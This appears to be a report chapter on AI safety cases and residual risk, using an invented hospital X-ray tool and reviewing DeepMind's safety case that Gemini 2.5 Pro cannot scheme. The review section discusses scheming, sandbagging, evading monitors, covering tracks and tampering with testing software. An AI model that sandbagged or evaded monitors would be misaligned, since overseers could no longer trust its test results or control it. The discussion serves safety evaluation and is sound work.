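For the new test, the hospital group could collect 500 urgent images, about six months' worth. If the tool missed 15 of them, the miss rate would again be 3%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 4.6%. That result would answer the defeater if the case needed a miss rate below 5%, but not if it needed one below 4%. The group should therefore decide which limit the case needs before it runs the test.

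The night-time defeater could hold even if the yearly figures look good. Suppose radiologists read 98% of the 100,000 images on time, and 10,000 of the images arrive at night. All 2,000 late readings could be of night-time images, in which case one night-time image in five was read late.

The harm figure is harder to settle. If the group found 100 past cases of a late reading, with serious harm in five of them, the result would match the 5% estimate, but the upper bound would be about 10%, and the group probably couldn't find many more cases. It could also ask a second group of doctors for an estimate without showing them the first group's estimate. Some doubt would still remain, and the group would have to record it.

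A defeater can also be mistaken. An apparent breach of the four-hour limit might come from a clock that nobody set back when summer time ended in October. Both the defeater and the answer to it should stay in the case, so that later readers don't raise it again and can check whether the answer still holds.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method that makes the search for defeaters part of writing and reviewing a case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes the method's aim as "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. This confidence falls short of certainty, since people may still be wrong about something nobody has reason to suspect.

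Authors who use the method state the theories behind their arguments. A theory is a self-contained description of an assurance technique that includes an argument for why and under which conditions it works. For example, a theory about statistical bounds on failure rates could have conditions such as independent trials. The X-ray case could then cite this theory, and a reviewer would check whether the 1,000 images met its conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby think authors could in principle assemble much of a case from a library of such theories.

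Authors and reviewers then search the case for defeaters. They can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the original case does not justify its conclusion. To do so, they don't have to prove that the system is dangerous.

The method also includes a way to weigh evidence. A reviewer asks how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

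Suppose the hospital group sends ten dummy images into the queue at night and radiologists read all ten within the time limit. If they meet the limit 99% of the time, the probability of this result is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If they meet it 80% of the time, the probability is 0.80¹⁰, or about 11%. The result is about eight times as likely at 99% as at 80%, so it is good evidence for the higher rate. A written policy would be about equally likely in both cases, because the hospital would probably have one whether or not anyone followed it.

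Under Assurance 2.0, the authors list any doubts that remain at the end (residual doubts), assess the risk each one brings, and tell whoever has to accept that risk. The uncertain harm figure for the X-ray tool would go on this list.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried the method on a published safety case for a frontier model. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Their conclusion follows from two claims if both are true. The first is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running, to cause such harm. The second, based on tests, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least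 one of these abilities.

Six people reviewed the case, each for about one day a week over three months, or about four person-months in total. Together they had experience in system safety, machine learning, AI governance and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. Because one of the reviewers was Bloomfield, an inventor of Assurance 2.0, the review demonstrates the method but does not independently test it.

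The team studied the method, and then each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the later findings. The team then checked the case's scope, purpose and logic, modeled the system in use, and worked out four pathways to severe harm. Meanwhile, members weighed the test results and read the literature DeepMind had cited. Finally, following advice from Leveson, they wrote three counter-cases to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as a remedy for the authors' confirmation bias.

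#### Strengths and purpose

The reviewers praised Phuong and colleagues for presenting their argument clearly and for avoiding the harder task of proving that the model was aligned with its developers' aims. They also considered the tests thoughtful and approved of their release for others to use. Ten of the 20 weaknesses, or defeaters, on the reviewers' final list came from DeepMind's own paper.

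It was unclear whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release. The published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests a practical role, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation, then judged the case as if it were meant to support a deployment decision. That is a fair way to test whether it could support one, but the criticisms matter much less if DeepMind meant the case as research.

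#### Claims and pathways to harm

The top claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument addressed only scheming. The paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The paper also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which had roughly 185,000 employees.

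DeepMind's argument for the stealth threshold rested partly on a claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike incident meets their definition and is enough to refute the claim as worded.

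Some pathways to harm involve no scheming. For example, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, the agent changes some server settings, and a colleague approves the change without noticing that it could bring down Google's cloud services. The assurance case's top claim therefore needs narrower wording, but this doesn't weaken the argument about scheming.

Another pathway involves the memory, tools and planning software that a deployed agent has in addition to the model. DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself, and its tests covered only one of the 11 components the reviewers identified in the deployed system. The agent could learn much about its situation from documents in its prompt instead of having to work it out, and a series of harmless-looking actions could together give it dangerous access. A model might therefore need less stealth and situational awareness of its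 own to cause harm than DeepMind assumed when setting its thresholds.

#### What the tests supported

Two reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, and graded the support in words such as "moderate" and "weak". They found moderate support for two narrow claims. The first was that the model did not reliably show the stealth of the most skilled humans on DeepMind's tasks, and the second was that current models did not reliably show the particular signs of awareness that the tests measured. They found only weak support for the claims that mattered for deployment, which were that the model lacked the stealth or awareness needed to cause harm there.

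The reviewers thought the 11 tests of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct ones, because nine of them required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model that understood its situation quite well might still fail all nine because it was bad at using tools or gave up easily.

Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to the claim that the models lack stealth. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get forbidden content past a monitor. A model is more likely to fail these tests if it really lacks stealth. Another test measured long-term strategic rule-breaking, but a model that plans badly would fail it too. In a test of whether models could influence human decisions without detection, current models succeeded 35–56% of the time, which is weak evidence that they lack stealth.

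#### The counter-cases

In the first counter-case, the reviewers argued that DeepMind's tests could not justify its conclusion because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. They also objected more generally that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm, and that no known method can do this by black-box testing alone. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. If this objection is right, it defeats every safety case that relies only on behavioural tests.

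The second counter-case concerned human oversight. Phuong and colleagues had compared AI agents with employees, but agents work faster and produce more than people can review, and copies of the same model may all make the same mistake. Managers also have an economic incentive to supervise agents less. DeepMind had acknowledged several of these points without resolving them. This seems the most damaging counter-case, because the threshold of top human stealth makes sense only if agents are overseen at least as well as people are.

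In the third, the reviewers argued that testing a product is not enough without assurance about the organisation. A good test result is little evidence of how next month's version will behave if nobody controls changes, and a model that helps write the testing software might be able to tamper with it. The reviewers also wanted evidence that managers could stop a release and that the testers were competent.

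#### Limited contact with the developer

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers often could not tell whether a document was missing or merely unpublished. They say closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing material before spending more time on it. Instead, they had to write their own description of the deployed system and analyze for themselves how it could cause harm.

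The review also came too late to affect any decision about the model. Phuong and colleagues had expected their case to cover immediate successors within four months, but the review appeared about 11 months after the case. Even the three months of work would take up most of the interval between major releases, which Gomez and colleagues put at roughly 110 days. To get outside criticism in time to use it, a developer would have to show reviewers the argument before finishing the model.

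### Putting a number on confidence

A decision-maker who receives 20 defeaters may want a single figure for confidence in the case. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate one, such as giving each claim a probability and combining the probabilities in a network structured like the argument.

The result depends heavily on how the claims are related. Suppose an auditor is 90% confident in each of the four main claims for the X-ray tool. If the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If one underlying problem would make all four false, the probability could be as high as 90%. If at most one could be false, it would be 60%. The auditor rarely knows which assumption is closest to the truth, and all three calculations leave out the missing fifth claim about false alarms.

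Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, safety researchers at NASA, used counterexamples to show that techniques for quantifying confidence in an assurance case can produce implausible results. As an invented example, suppose a case covers ten hazards, one of which is a fuel leak onto a hot pipe, and the overall confidence is the average for all ten. If the auditor is 99% confident that the operator has controlled the other nine hazards but has no confidence that it has controlled the leak, the average is still 89%. Taking the lowest figure would avoid this mistake, but it would give the same result for one weak claim as for ten.

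Adler and Klaes quote the conclusion that there is "no plausible justification for relying on one of these techniques" when deciding which critical systems to deploy. Similarly, the reviewers of DeepMind's case published no numerical scores because the probabilities would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the outputs directly useful.

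Numbers are still appropriate for parts of a case. The bound on the X-ray tool's miss rate comes from counted images and a stated statistical method, so another auditor can check it. A figure of "87% confidence" in the whole case would mostly reflect the auditor's opinions, and a reader who saw only the figure could not tell which doubts had lowered it.

### Whether two auditors would agree

If confidence is partly a matter of judgement, two competent auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case. Adler and Klaes describe an ExamAI project workshop where experts from industry, German accident insurers and standards bodies discussed this problem. Ideally, every auditor would reach the same result. A standard procedure is not enough to ensure this, because it specifies how to assess a case but not when to accept it. Guidelines also differ on how to structure a case, and few people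 know both safety engineering and data science well.

The DeepMind review provides a little evidence on how far reviewers agree. After reading the case individually, the team members could all see that it was incomplete, but their experience clearly affected how readily they identified problems. They had all just studied the same method, so two unconnected auditors would probably agree less.

A high rate of agreement between auditors can also be due to chance. If two auditors each approve 90% of cases at random, they will both approve 81% and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A study of agreement therefore needs to correct for chance, and it should include cases with known faults. Even agreement beyond chance doesn't show that a verdict is correct, since BAE Systems, the ministry's team and QinetiQ all signed off the flawed Nimrod safety case.

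For the X-ray tool, the hospital group could ask two auditors to write down their defeaters and verdicts separately before they talk. If only one of them has noticed the problem at night, the other can add it to the list. If both have noticed it but disagree about how much it matters, more discussion may not help, and the group needs a rule set in advance. For example, the group might reject any case in which radiologists read fewer than 95% of night-time images on time. Such rules make verdicts more consistent, but they cover only the problems somebody foresaw.

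### Greenblatt's objection

Some critics doubt that AI developers should write safety cases for the public. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that writing a safety case harms researchers' reasoning, because they have to argue that a model is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. He expects this to be worse at AI companies because they very likely would not stop if they failed to make a good case. Everyone involved would know that the company had to produce some case, and they would be under pressure to make it look good.

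Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. Outside experts without a conflict of interest would review it and comment on anything the company had removed. The report would not need to state how large the risk is.

Greenblatt also considers the objection that his proposal could shift the burden of proof away from the developer. If a company only has to report evidence, it may seem free to proceed unless somebody else proves that its model is dangerous, so it could benefit from not looking for bad news. Greenblatt agrees that the developer should bear the burden of proof, but he expects that in practice companies would publish bad safety cases, and that pointing out how bad they were would not be enough to make anyone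 act.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing bad safety cases, written only to justify a release. Safety engineers have long warned of "paper safety", in which authors merely confirm what the organisation has already decided. Feakins and colleagues want developers to gather evidence about risks throughout development, and that evidence is close to what Greenblatt wants.

This is a good answer to the claim that safety cases are bad in principle, but Greenblatt is mainly predicting what companies under commercial pressure will do. The Nimrod case supports his prediction to some extent, because its authors worked in an industry that already knew how to write safety cases. A different document may not have helped, since staff who hid the scale of the open hazards in a safety case could have hidden it in a risk report too. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk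 cases" to remind authors that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

Developers can also combine the two formats. Greenblatt himself suggests that they could include a safety case in the risk report, where others would criticise it. For the X-ray tool, the hospital group's managers would then receive the vendor's case with the auditor's defeaters, any incident reports and a list of the questions nobody could answer.

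## Residual risk and how it is estimated

The managers of the invented hospital group now have an assurance case for the X-ray tool and a list of objections to it, but they still need an estimate of how many patients the tool will harm with every control in place. Feakins and colleagues regard a risk assessment as the basis of a safety case, because otherwise the people writing the case can argue that a system is safe without having worked out how dangerous it is.

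*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", a phrase from an ISO vocabulary. NIST is now revising the framework. "Treatment" is broader than "control". As Ziosi and colleagues point out, it includes transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it, and neither reduces harm. If the hospital group insured itself against lawsuits over missed images, it would have treated a financial risk, but the tool would harm just as many patients. For safety purposes only controls count, so "residual risk" here means the risk that remains after people have applied them.

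NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes negative residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". A reader could take "unmitigated" to exclude risks that a control has reduced but not removed, which make up much of residual risk. "Sum" also implies that the risks can be added together, which is hard when the harms are of different kinds.

### Earlier risk, past harm and residual doubt

Before controls, the X-ray tool's risk was five serious harms a year. That figure helps the group judge how much the controls reduce the risk, but it doesn't measure the risk in the hospitals, which would use the tool with the controls in place.

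A hospital's record of past harm may not reflect its risk of future harm, because the hospital may have fixed the cause of earlier harms or may have avoided harm by luck. If the tool caused an average of 0.4 serious harms a year, independently of one another, about two years in three would pass without any. Even at an average of two a year, about one year in seven would pass without any.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a residual doubt as a defeater that the people making a case could not fully resolve or chose not to. Residual risk is about what may happen in the world, while residual doubt is mostly about the argument. For example, the possibility that a radiologist will read an unflagged image too late is a risk to a patient. The possibility that doctors misestimated how often this does serious harm is a doubt about the case. A study of medical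 records could remove that doubt without making any patient safer.

The line between the two is slightly blurred. Bloomfield and Rushby also count some uncertainty about a system's surroundings as residual doubt. For example, engineers may design a system to survive one failed sensor because experience suggests this is enough, but two could still fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a separate category, "contextual doubt", for outside conditions that a developer cannot control.

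Bloomfield and Rushby assess the risk of leaving a doubt unresolved by combining the likelihood that the assurance case's authors were wrong to leave it with the worst consequences if they were. If the risk is too high, the doubt has to go back to the authors as an ordinary defeater. Doubts with lower risk can stay, but someone has to count them. For example, when people review a code checker's warnings by hand and may make mistakes, "10 might be OK, but not 100".

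### The calculation

For a hazard with a measurable failure rate, the calculation is short:

expected harms = exposure × failure rate after controls × chance of harm given failure

Exposure is how often the system faces a situation where it could fail in the relevant way. For the X-ray tool, that is 1,000 urgent images a year. The failure rate is 4%, the upper bound from the test of the more sensitive setting. At that rate, the tool would miss 40 urgent images a year. These numbers are invented.

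| Effect of the four-hour rule | Missed images a year | Chance of serious harm per miss | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the chance of harm | 40 | 1% | 0.4 |
| None | 40 | 5% | 2 |

The result depends far more on the harm figure than on the test. If the group used the measured miss rate of 3% instead of the upper bound, the first result would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. A test ten times as large, with the same miss rate, would lower the bound to about 3.3% and the result to 0.33. But the result changes fivefold depending on whether the four-hour rule works, and the 1% and 5% are both estimates. The group would therefore learn more from the records of patients whose images were read late than from thousands of extra test images.

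The 0.4 also combines a pessimistic miss rate with an optimistic harm figure, so it is neither a best estimate nor a safe upper limit. Using the pessimistic end of every range would avoid false comfort, but it could make the total far too high, since the factors are unlikely to all be that bad at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) handles this with Monte Carlo simulation. Experts give a best guess and a range for each factor. A computer then draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The spread shows how much uncertainty the experts' ranges leave in the total, though it is only as good as those ranges.

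Murray and colleagues also multiply by the size of the harm, which they measure in dollars in their work on cyberattacks, so the product is an expected annual loss. The hospital group should keep severity separate. If it scored a death as 100 times as bad as a minor injury, one death every ten years would get the same score as ten minor injuries every year, and managers could not tell from the score which risk they were being asked to accept.

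### Controls that fail together

Suppose a chat service has two filters for harmful requests, and each misses 10% of them. Multiplying the rates to get a combined miss rate of 1% is valid only if the filters fail independently. If both miss the same requests, for example those in a language that neither handles well, the second filter adds nothing and 10% get through. If they never miss the same request, none get through. The two miss rates alone therefore establish only that the combined rate is between 0% and 10%.

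The same problem arises with confidence in claims, as it did for the four main claims for the X-ray tool. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) suggests that when nobody knows how closely two lines of support are related, assessors try several assumptions to see whether the choice matters.

For filters, an auditor can measure the dependence directly:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

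The auditor runs the second filter on the harmful requests that got past the first. If the first missed 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and the second missed 40 of those 100, the pair misses 4%, which is four times the 1% obtained by multiplying the filters' separate miss rates. The combined rate could be higher in real use, because attackers look for requests that get past both filters.

Some controls work only as a sequence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considers a plan for taking an AI system offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. Staff have to detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and shut the system down within another day. If confidence in these steps is 48%, 81% and 56%, to use illustrative figures, confidence in the whole plan is their product, about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that multiplication is exact here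 because each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. It would be wrong to describe the steps as three layers of protection, since the plan fails if any one of them fails.

The X-ray calculation also has a hidden dependence, because it applies the same 1% chance of harm to every missed patient. Many of the missed images in the test came from portable machines, whose patients are often very ill, and a four-hour wait may be too long for them. The rule could therefore work well for most patients but do little for those the tool misses. The group could check this by asking doctors to estimate the effect of a four-hour wait on each of the 30 patients whose images the tool missed in the test.

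### Adding different harms

Average rates of the same kind of harm can be added, whether or not the hazards are related. Ten hazards that each cause an average of 0.04 serious harms a year together cause an average of 0.4 a year. Dependence between the hazards affects when the harms occur. If one fault triggers all ten hazards, several patients may come to harm in the same week after years without an incident.

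The X-ray tool's false alarms also make routine patients wait longer, and a security flaw could expose medical images. Hours of waiting, serious injuries and leaked records have no natural common unit. The group could convert them all into money or years of healthy life, but someone would have to decide how many hours of waiting equal one serious injury. Managers who saw only the total would not know what that person decided. Murray and colleagues largely avoid the problem in their cyber models by counting only economic damage.

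*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a much wider range of risks. In this study, 272 experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, in areas from discrimination and privacy to system failures. Estimates like these can help a government decide which risks to examine first. They are a weaker basis for calculating total risk, because any severity scale that covers both discrimination and system failures includes a judgement about how the two compare.

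The hospital group would do better to list each kind of harm separately, along with the people who bear it. A single total could show an improvement for patients overall while either the urgent or the routine patients were worse off.

### Hazards nobody has identified

The calculation covers only hazards on the list. The earlier comparison of two hazard lists for a warfarin service suggested that about 80 risks were on neither, but an estimate of how many hazards are missing does not show how much harm they could do. The line for unidentified hazards should read "not estimated", because a blank or a zero would suggest that they pose little or no risk. NIST similarly notes that risks people cannot measure properly may be high or low. In its framework, it asks organisations to document any risks they will not or cannot measure.

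van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, discuss an extreme case, robots that keep learning after people start to use them. Designers cannot foresee what such a robot will learn or where people will use it. They can simulate possible futures, but they don't know how probable those futures are, so they have nothing to put into the calculation. van Lier and colleagues compare the problem to building a playground. Nobody can predict how each child will fall, but builders can limit the height of the climbing frame and put soft ground under it.

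Controls of this kind reduce the harm from a failure without anyone having to predict its cause. For the X-ray tool, the hospital group could give radiologists a switch that returns the queue to its old order. The switch would limit the damage from any sorting fault they noticed, including one nobody had predicted. It would not help with unnoticed faults or with faults outside the queue, such as a leak of images.

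Developers of frontier models often plan to watch for new dangers after release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a circular problem with this approach. A company monitors for new kinds of cyberattack because it cannot foresee them all. If a reviewer doubts that the monitoring is fast enough, the company has to assess the risk that it is too slow, which requires estimating the damage from attacks that nobody can yet describe. The paper suggests relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from damage. That seems sensible, although a company would still have to show that it could recover from kinds of damage it had not anticipated.

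### Catastrophes without a failure rate

Aircraft engineers have long had to assess the risk of failures too rare to measure by testing. Catastrophic failures must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with no other information, a billion hours without a failure would give only about a 50% chance of another billion without one. Testing one aircraft for that long would take about 115,000 years. Regulators can still certify aircraft because engineers know the design and how it was checked, which gives them good reason to believe that the software has few or no critical faults. With enough prior confidence, a test without failures supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times the length of the test. Developers of frontier models don't understand their systems nearly as well, so they cannot simply adopt this method.

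Estimates for frontier models draw on three other sources. A threat model sets out who might cause a catastrophe and by what steps. Capability tests measure how well the AI model performs related tasks. Experts then judge how much a model with those results would help at each step. A company that checks only capability thresholds does not measure the risk itself, as Murray and colleagues point out, so it cannot say how much risk remains with its safeguards in place.

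The risk of cyberattacks is easier to estimate than the risk of biological attacks, because experts can consult decades of records of software flaws and security breaches. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts estimating the risk of biological attacks have to reason mostly about events that have never happened.

Even for cyberattacks, the estimates vary widely. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine security experts estimated the factors, discussed their reasoning and then estimated the factors again. The team also asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to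 play five different experts.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so estimates 70% lower on all three quantities would make the total 37 times lower. In the largest actual gap, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

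The team relied on simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. In two of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts thought the tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. Human experts made odd estimates too. One gave a figure a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having ignored the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them to help experts find exactly where they disagree, which is a good reason to publish even poor estimates.

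*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected estimates of biological risk from 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The historical record cannot show which figure is closer. By the rule of three, even 50 years without a biological attack on that scale would only put the annual rate below about 6%, and only if the risk had stayed constant. Multiplying 0.3% by 100,000 deaths gives an average of 300 deaths a year, which a fairly common type of accident could also cause.

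Researchers can at least check forecasts about the steps leading to a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, participants predicted the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting many kinds of events, did better than experts in biosecurity or virology. Participants also expected that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement in laboratory skill, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Laboratory skill is presumably just one of the obstacles an attacker faces.

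After the participants saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved much closer together. Both learning and conformity may have contributed, and the trial cannot separate the two. Success at predicting a laboratory trial also does not show that someone can predict an epidemic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still lists as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model's abilities would help with a given step of a cyberattack. Some workshop participants distrusted simulated experts, but interest in testing them was strong because human experts are scarce and expensive.

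An auditor who receives an estimate of this kind should ask for every expert's figure as well as the median, because a median of 0.3% can come from experts who nearly agree or from experts whose figures differ by a factor of a thousand.

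## When a residual risk is acceptable

Even with a perfect estimate of the residual risk, the hospital group's managers would need a criterion for deciding whether to accept it. Engineers, regulators and lawyers use several acceptance criteria, and these can lead to opposite decisions about the same system.

The figures for the X-ray tool are invented. Assume that radiologists reading urgent images too late causes serious harm to two patients a year without the tool and 0.4 a year with it. Before the tool, radiologists read images from portable machines first, so late reading seriously harmed only 0.05 of those patients a year, or one every 20 years. With the tool, portable images go to the front only if the tool flags them. It misses 12% of the 100 urgent portable images each year, and 1% of the missed patients come to serious harm, or 0.12 patients a year. The group could pay a second reader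 £60,000 a year to check portable images as they arrive. This would prevent at most 0.12 harms a year, so each prevented harm would cost at least £500,000.

### Fixed limits

The simplest criterion is a numerical limit on the risk. Britain's best-known limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because the public knew too little to judge how the state regulated nuclear safety. According to HSE, the word "tolerable" was new in discussions of industrial risk.

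HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these boundaries for one person's risk of death in a year:

| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable, if as low as reasonably practicable | Between the two | Between the two |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

HSE has a separate limit for industrial disasters. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. That figure comes from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

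The argument for a limit assumes that everyone has a right to some minimum of protection. Benefits to other people cannot cancel a right, so nobody may expose a person to more than a certain level of risk, however useful the activity.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 does not follow from the argument, though. Risktec, a risk consultancy, explains that HSE chose it because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced. A limit chosen this way is based on the risk people once put up with, which may have been too high. The limit is also very loose. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was 1 in 12,984, so the risk even in that dangerous work was about a thirteenth of the limit. HSE concedes that its limits "rarely bite", because they come from the activities that are hardest to control and because public concern often plays a far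 greater part in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable.

Whether the X-ray tool meets the limits depends on which patients are counted. The limits concern deaths, so suppose, to be cautious, that every serious harm is a death and that each patient has one X-ray a year. Spread over all 100,000 patients, 0.4 deaths a year is a risk of 1 in 250,000, well within the public limit. But for the 1,000 patients with an urgent image, the risk is 1 in 2,500, which is over the limit, and for the 100 with an urgent portable image, it is about 1 in 830. HSE wants risk assessed for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed, so the average over all patients would be hard to defend.

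Yet rejecting the tool for this reason would be perverse, because urgent patients face a risk of 1 in 500 without it. HSE designed its limits for risks created by work, not for risks to people who are already ill. The limits also don't depend on how bad the alternative is.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In 1949 the English Court of Appeal ruled against the National Coal Board in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a timberman who died when a hidden defect caused the side of an underground road to fall on him. The law required mine owners to keep such roads secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable". The legal advice body CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) recounts that more than half of the existing roads had artificial supports, but the Board's officials had never considered whether it was practicable to support this one.

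The court held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can leave out a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. This is now the test for whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an organisation must take a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The organisation may therefore have to spend more than the benefit is worth, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require.

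One argument for this bias starts from the premise that people who create a risk owe protection to those they expose. They cannot owe unlimited protection, since some risk would remain whatever they spent. But if they spend too little, other people's health suffers, while if they spend too much, they lose only money, so it is reasonable to make them err on the side of spending.

Nobody has fixed how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross. HSE has no formula, but its nuclear inspectors start from figures that it gave the Sizewell B inquiry. For workers, costs may be up to three times the benefits. For the public, the factor is 2 for low risks and 10 for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* also puts a money value on preventing each kind of harm, in 2003 prices. With those values, the decision about the second reader depends on what "serious harm" means:

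| If each serious harm were | Value of preventing it | Cost divided by value | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death | £1,336,800 | 0.4 | Required |
| A permanently incapacitating injury | £207,200 | 2.4 | Required at a factor of 3 or 10, but not at 2 |
| An injury that heals within about four months | £20,500 | 24 | Not required |

Today's values would be higher, which favours the second reader, but the reader would probably prevent fewer than 0.12 harms a year. Either way, the hospital group could not argue that it lacks the money, because HSE ignores whether a particular organisation can afford a measure.

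The group should also consider a cheaper option, going back to reading portable images first. If this returned the harm to 0.05 a year, the second reader could prevent no more than that, at a cost of at least £1.2 million per harm prevented. An expensive measure can therefore look necessary only because a cheaper one has not been tried. Reading portable images first would delay other images a little. Under HSE's guidance, if a measure shifts the same hazard from one person to another, the added risk counts against its benefit.

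A more serious problem with ALARP is that a small enough probability makes almost any precaution look too expensive. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283, so even if the company spends 10 times the benefit, it might reasonably stop at about £93,000. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, that limit would be £9.3 million. Estimates of the probability of an AI disaster can easily differ by the same factor of 100, so a developer could justify a tiny safety budget by choosing a low one.

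HSE says duty-holders should vary their assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes, and that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk or excuse anyone from following good practice. This works well for chemical plants, where engineers have decades of good practice to compare with, but there may be very little established practice for a new kind of AI system.

The legal basis is also open to some doubt. *Legislation and proportionality*, from SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. HSE acknowledges that the courts make the final decision and have given little guidance.

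### No worse than what is replaced

European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Ziosi and colleagues describe it as requiring a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The principle is attractive because nobody has to decide how much risk is tolerable in general. People already live with the existing risk, so they have no new reason to complain if a new system adds nothing to it.

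The X-ray tool passes easily, because 0.4 is less than 2. But the first premise may be weak, since people can live with a risk without having accepted it. Suppose the hospital group had cut its radiology staff last year, raising the harm from 0.3 to 2 a year. The tool would then reduce a problem the group had created. GAMAB partly deals with this by using the state of the art as its baseline instead of whatever the operator already has.

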